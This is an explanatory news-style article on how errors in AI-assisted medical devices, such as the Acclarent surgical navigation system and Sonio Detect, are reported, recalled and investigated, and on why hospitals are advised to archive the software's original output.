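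Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas, alleging that the AI in a system sold by Acclarent contributed to their injuries. One claims that the company was content with 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. The company says the AI labels parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points. The instrument's position on the screen normally depends on tracking and registration, so an error in either could make that position wrong even if every label were correct.

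According to a lawyer in one of the cases, the surgeon's records show that he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, but those records are under a protective order. Even if the account is accurate, it would show only what the surgeon believed. To decide whether a review had failed, investigators would need to know what the screen showed, whether the surgeon had tested it by touching a known landmark, and whether that test could have revealed the error.

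Incident reports rarely contain such details, and they leave out most of the errors that reviewers catch. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary. If a technologist notices the missing vein and redraws it, the FDA will probably never hear about the error. But somebody evidently noticed the wrong labels that led to the Sonio Detect report, so checking may have worked in that case.

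Recalls are more reliable evidence that a product had a problem, because someone has decided that it needs correcting or withdrawing. Reuters cites a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that many problems are found only after release. The figures don't show whether clinicians had missed these problems, because a company may find a fault itself or recall a device for a reason that no reviewer could have seen.

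Hospitals can make incidents easier to investigate by saving the program's original output as well as the approved version. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that information about the software version can disappear when files move between systems, and recommends archiving the original files. For the liver patient, an investigator could then compare the two versions to see whether the program had missed the vein or someone had erased it during review.
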